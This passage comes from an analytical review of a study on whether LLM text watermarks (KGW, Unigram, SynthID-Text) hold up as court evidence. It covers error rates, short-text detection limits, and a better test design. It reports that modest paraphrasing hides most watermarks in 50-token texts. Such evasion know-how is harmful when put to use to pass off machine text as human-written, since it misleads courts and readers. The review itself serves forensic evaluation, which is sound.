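Tamim and Khan also found that moving the threshold by 10% reversed 93.6% of the SynthID-Text verdicts. But the threshold is 0.5, so a 10% change is 0.05, or nearly four standard deviations at this text length. Moving KGW's threshold by as many standard deviations would take it from z = 4 to almost 0 or almost 8, which would also change most of its verdicts.

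The KGW and Unigram detectors flagged none of 237 controls, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.6%. That limit is about 500 times the nominal rate, so the test can't confirm the nominal rate.

### The rewrites that the filter discarded

The filter rejected any rewrite with a similarity score below 0.75 and any that changed too few words. It kept about 34% of the rewrites for KGW and Unigram and 23% for SynthID-Text. Tamim and Khan call the remaining rewrites a conservative subset, because a prosecutor would find them hardest to dismiss.

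Rejecting garbled rewrites probably lowers the removal rate, since garbling tends to destroy the watermark. But rejecting rewrites that changed little raises it, because the watermark is most likely to survive in those.

The effect could be large. The yield implies about 900 attempts for KGW, or 30 per text. If they were spread evenly, the nine detected texts had 270 rewrites, of which the filter kept 100. The removal rate over all 270 could be anywhere from 37% to 100%. The lower figure is unlikely, and an attacker whose first rewrite changes too little can try again. Still, a count of detections among the rejected rewrites would have given the actual rate.

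### What the evidence means in court

The study does establish that, with the toolkit's default settings, a detector will miss most watermarked passages of 50 tokens, and that modest rewording will hide the rest. Both results match what the arithmetic predicts, which makes them more credible than nine texts alone would. Google DeepMind says that SynthID can work on as few as three sentences, and 50 tokens is usually two or three. A watermark is therefore unlikely to be much help to an examiner with one disputed email.

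Tamim and Khan also make a strong case for the courtroom standard. Machine-learning researchers usually report average accuracy over many texts, but an expert witness has to defend a conclusion about a single text. Courts admitted methods such as bite-mark comparison and hair microscopy for years before anyone checked them properly, and innocent people went to prison. Tamim and Khan want to find the faults in watermark evidence before lawyers rely on it.

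The study goes further than its data in concluding that the schemes have no usable error rate because the detector misses most of its own watermarks. A high miss rate can still be known precisely, and it matters less to an accused person than a false positive does. If KGW's nominal rate holds, a flag at z = 4 is about 10,000 times as likely for an unaltered watermarked text as for an unwatermarked one. A flag would then be strong evidence of a watermark, though the absence of one would mean almost nothing. The study's better argument is that error rates change with the model, the settings and the amount of rewriting, so a figure from one experiment may not apply to the text in dispute.

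Tamim and Khan also scored each scheme on 12 criteria of their own, with a pass mark of 40 out of 60 points. Unigram got exactly 40, although its detector missed the most texts. They present this as a warning about checklists.

*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), which combines three existing watermark families, applies the Daubert factors much more leniently and concludes that its own benchmark satisfies four of them. It counts the paper's submission as peer review and the benchmark's measured accuracy as the known error rate. But submitting a paper does not mean it has been reviewed, and an accuracy figure does not give a court the false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

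The rules for such evidence are still unsettled. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine output that no expert presents, as UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* explains. In May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to advance the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that it is more than three years from taking effect.

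Tamim and Khan acknowledge most of the limits of their experiment: short texts, a small sample, a single seed, one type of attack, two model families, and no test of Google's production system. They doubt that other models would change the forensic conclusion. They are probably right for 50-token texts, but the conclusion could change for longer ones.

### A redesigned test

The easiest improvement would be to rewrite more texts fewer times. If Tamim and Khan had used their 900 KGW attempts on 900 different texts, the same detection rate and yield would have left about 90 distinct texts that the detector had caught and the filter had accepted. If all 90 had lost their watermarks, the lower end of the interval would be about 96% instead of 66%. Repeated rewrites are useful for estimating how many attempts an attacker needs, and those results should be reported separately for each text.

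The texts should also be longer. Based on the KGW scores implied by the study, about 115 tokens would be enough to detect 90% of unaltered texts at z = 4. If paraphrase halved the signal per token, detecting the same share would take about 460 tokens. Testing at 50, 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens would show at what length, if any, watermark evidence becomes useful. *ByteMark* (2026) fixes the length for three of its schemes by preventing the model from stopping before 200 tokens. It also sets each detector's threshold on the same human-written texts, at a target false-positive rate of 1%.

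A courtroom test needs a result at a 1% false positive rate, for comparison with other research, and another at a much lower rate. The threshold for each rate needs to be set separately for each text length. Otherwise, the test can follow the protocol for a fair comparison, with each control text taken from a different source.

The most useful output for the court would be a likelihood ratio for the disputed text's score, meaning how much more often watermarked texts get such a score than unwatermarked ones. The expert could give one ratio for unaltered text and another for paraphrased text. If the two differ greatly, the court would need other evidence about whether someone had paraphrased the text.
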